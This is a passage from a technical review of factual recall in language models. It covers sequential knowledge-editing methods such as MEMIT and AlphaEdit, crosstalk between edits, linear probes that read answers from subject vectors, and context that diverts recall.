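Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap makes collapse unavoidable in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. When they made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time, two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000. When they solved for all 10,000 edits together, editing still worked. Both cases used the same facts, so overlapping cues cannot be the whole explanation.

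What matters is how each update accounts for the earlier ones. MEMIT's update protects the model's original cues but not those of previous edits. Liu and colleagues derived a rule that protects both. If old and new pairs count equally, it is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(A⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where A is C plus the outer product k kᵀ of every edited cue so far, including the new one. Each update still adds one outer product, but the final matrix is the same as if all the edits had been made together. This exact match requires the cues and targets to stay fixed, which can fail when edits to one layer change the inputs to the next.

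The researchers also proved worst-case bounds on the size of the weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it protects their cues. The bound stays constant with the new rule. The table gives results for this rule on Qwen3-8B with two sets of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
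|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statements | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Unrelated prompts with unchanged answers | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The rule preserves the edits and the model's general abilities, but not the model's answers to other prompts. On CounterFact, most of those answers had already changed after 1,000 edits.

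A more direct test is to reduce the crosstalk and see whether earlier edits last longer. *ManiEdit* (2026) constrains each update so that it has little effect on the cues of earlier edits. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the constraint substantially reduced this crosstalk over 500 edits. Doubling the number of edits to 1,000 lowered the method's two scores for reproducing edited text by 1.0 and 2.3 points, compared with more than 11 for a competing method. This is evidence that crosstalk is a cause of forgetting, although the methods may differ in other ways.

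Crosstalk between facts does not easily explain how a model can lose its general abilities but keep its edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports such cases after 1,000 edits. MMLU accuracy was 27.5% for a Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit and 24.3% for a Mistral model edited with MEMIT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT still scored 60.5%. Edit success was 100% throughout. The MEMIT runs used fewer text samples than usual to estimate the covariance, which may have weakened the method's protection of existing knowledge.

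*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rival explanation. As edits accumulate, the main directions of variation in the model's hidden vectors drift, especially those with little variance. The crosstalk formula assumes that cues stay fixed. If they move, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and the damage can spread well beyond the edited facts.

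### How often a fact appears

The theory for pairs of unequal frequency predicts that a larger model recalls rarer facts. Smith and colleagues found that model size and the number of publications on a topic together help to predict recall, which agrees with this theory. Jia and colleagues add that Lu and colleagues' models preferentially memorized both frequent facts and difficult ones. Frequency alone does not predict the preference for difficult facts.

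The number of publications only approximates how often a fact appears in the pretraining text. Frequent facts also tend to appear in more varied wording and next to more related facts, and either could improve recall without changing crosstalk. The optimizer also matters, since Muon narrows the gap between common and rare facts. A better test would count appearances in the training data and compare equally frequent facts whose cues overlap with others to different degrees. If crosstalk limits recall, the model should fail first on facts whose cues overlap more.

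### Reading answers from subject vectors

In small models with trainable embeddings, a linear map can recover a subject's answers from its vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests for the same structure in five pretrained models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. For each relation, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the hidden vector at the subject's last token to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, then tested it on subjects outside its training set.

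The probes worked far better than chance for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They were usually most accurate 50% to 80% of the way through the network, though the best layer for a single model and category ranged from a quarter of the depth to the end. For people, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. The layers in between must therefore add much of the information, or at least make it easier for the probes to read.

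The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They used three of the models and tested each only on facts it could recall. Hits@1, the share of cases in which the correct token scores highest in the whole vocabulary, was 0.53 to 0.55 at the best layer. Always guessing the most common answer would give 0.14 to 0.18.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change the vectors to see whether the model's answers changed, a test they did run on their small models. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Real facts are also easier to guess than random ones. A French name suggests that a person speaks French, so a probe can be right about someone new without reading a stored fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hits@1 was 0.86 for languages spoken but only 0.35 for place of birth, which is harder to infer from a name.

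Even if a vector contains the answer, an earlier MLP could have looked it up and added it. The model's errors would be more informative. Small models with learned embeddings mix up different answers about the same subject more often than a lookup table would, but researchers have not yet tested whether pretrained models do the same.

### Context that diverts recall

A model can also give a wrong answer even when the stored fact is intact. Jiang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Jia and colleagues, observed that changing the context can easily change which fact a language model retrieves. This can happen even when the context does not make the fact any less true. For example, a prompt could correctly say that the Space Needle is not in Paris and then ask which city it is in.

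Jiang and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention gathers information from the whole prompt. Suppose the weights return the vector for Seattle with strength 0.5, while attention adds the vector for Paris with strength 0.6. If the two vectors are orthogonal, Paris scores higher, although the stored pair has not changed.

However, this would happen with any form of storage, because attention can copy a word from the prompt without using the memory. To tell copying apart from a failed lookup, researchers could block attention from the last position to "Paris". If the model then answers "Seattle", the lookup had worked but the copied word had outweighed its result. If the answer is still wrong, the extra words may have altered the cue before the lookup.
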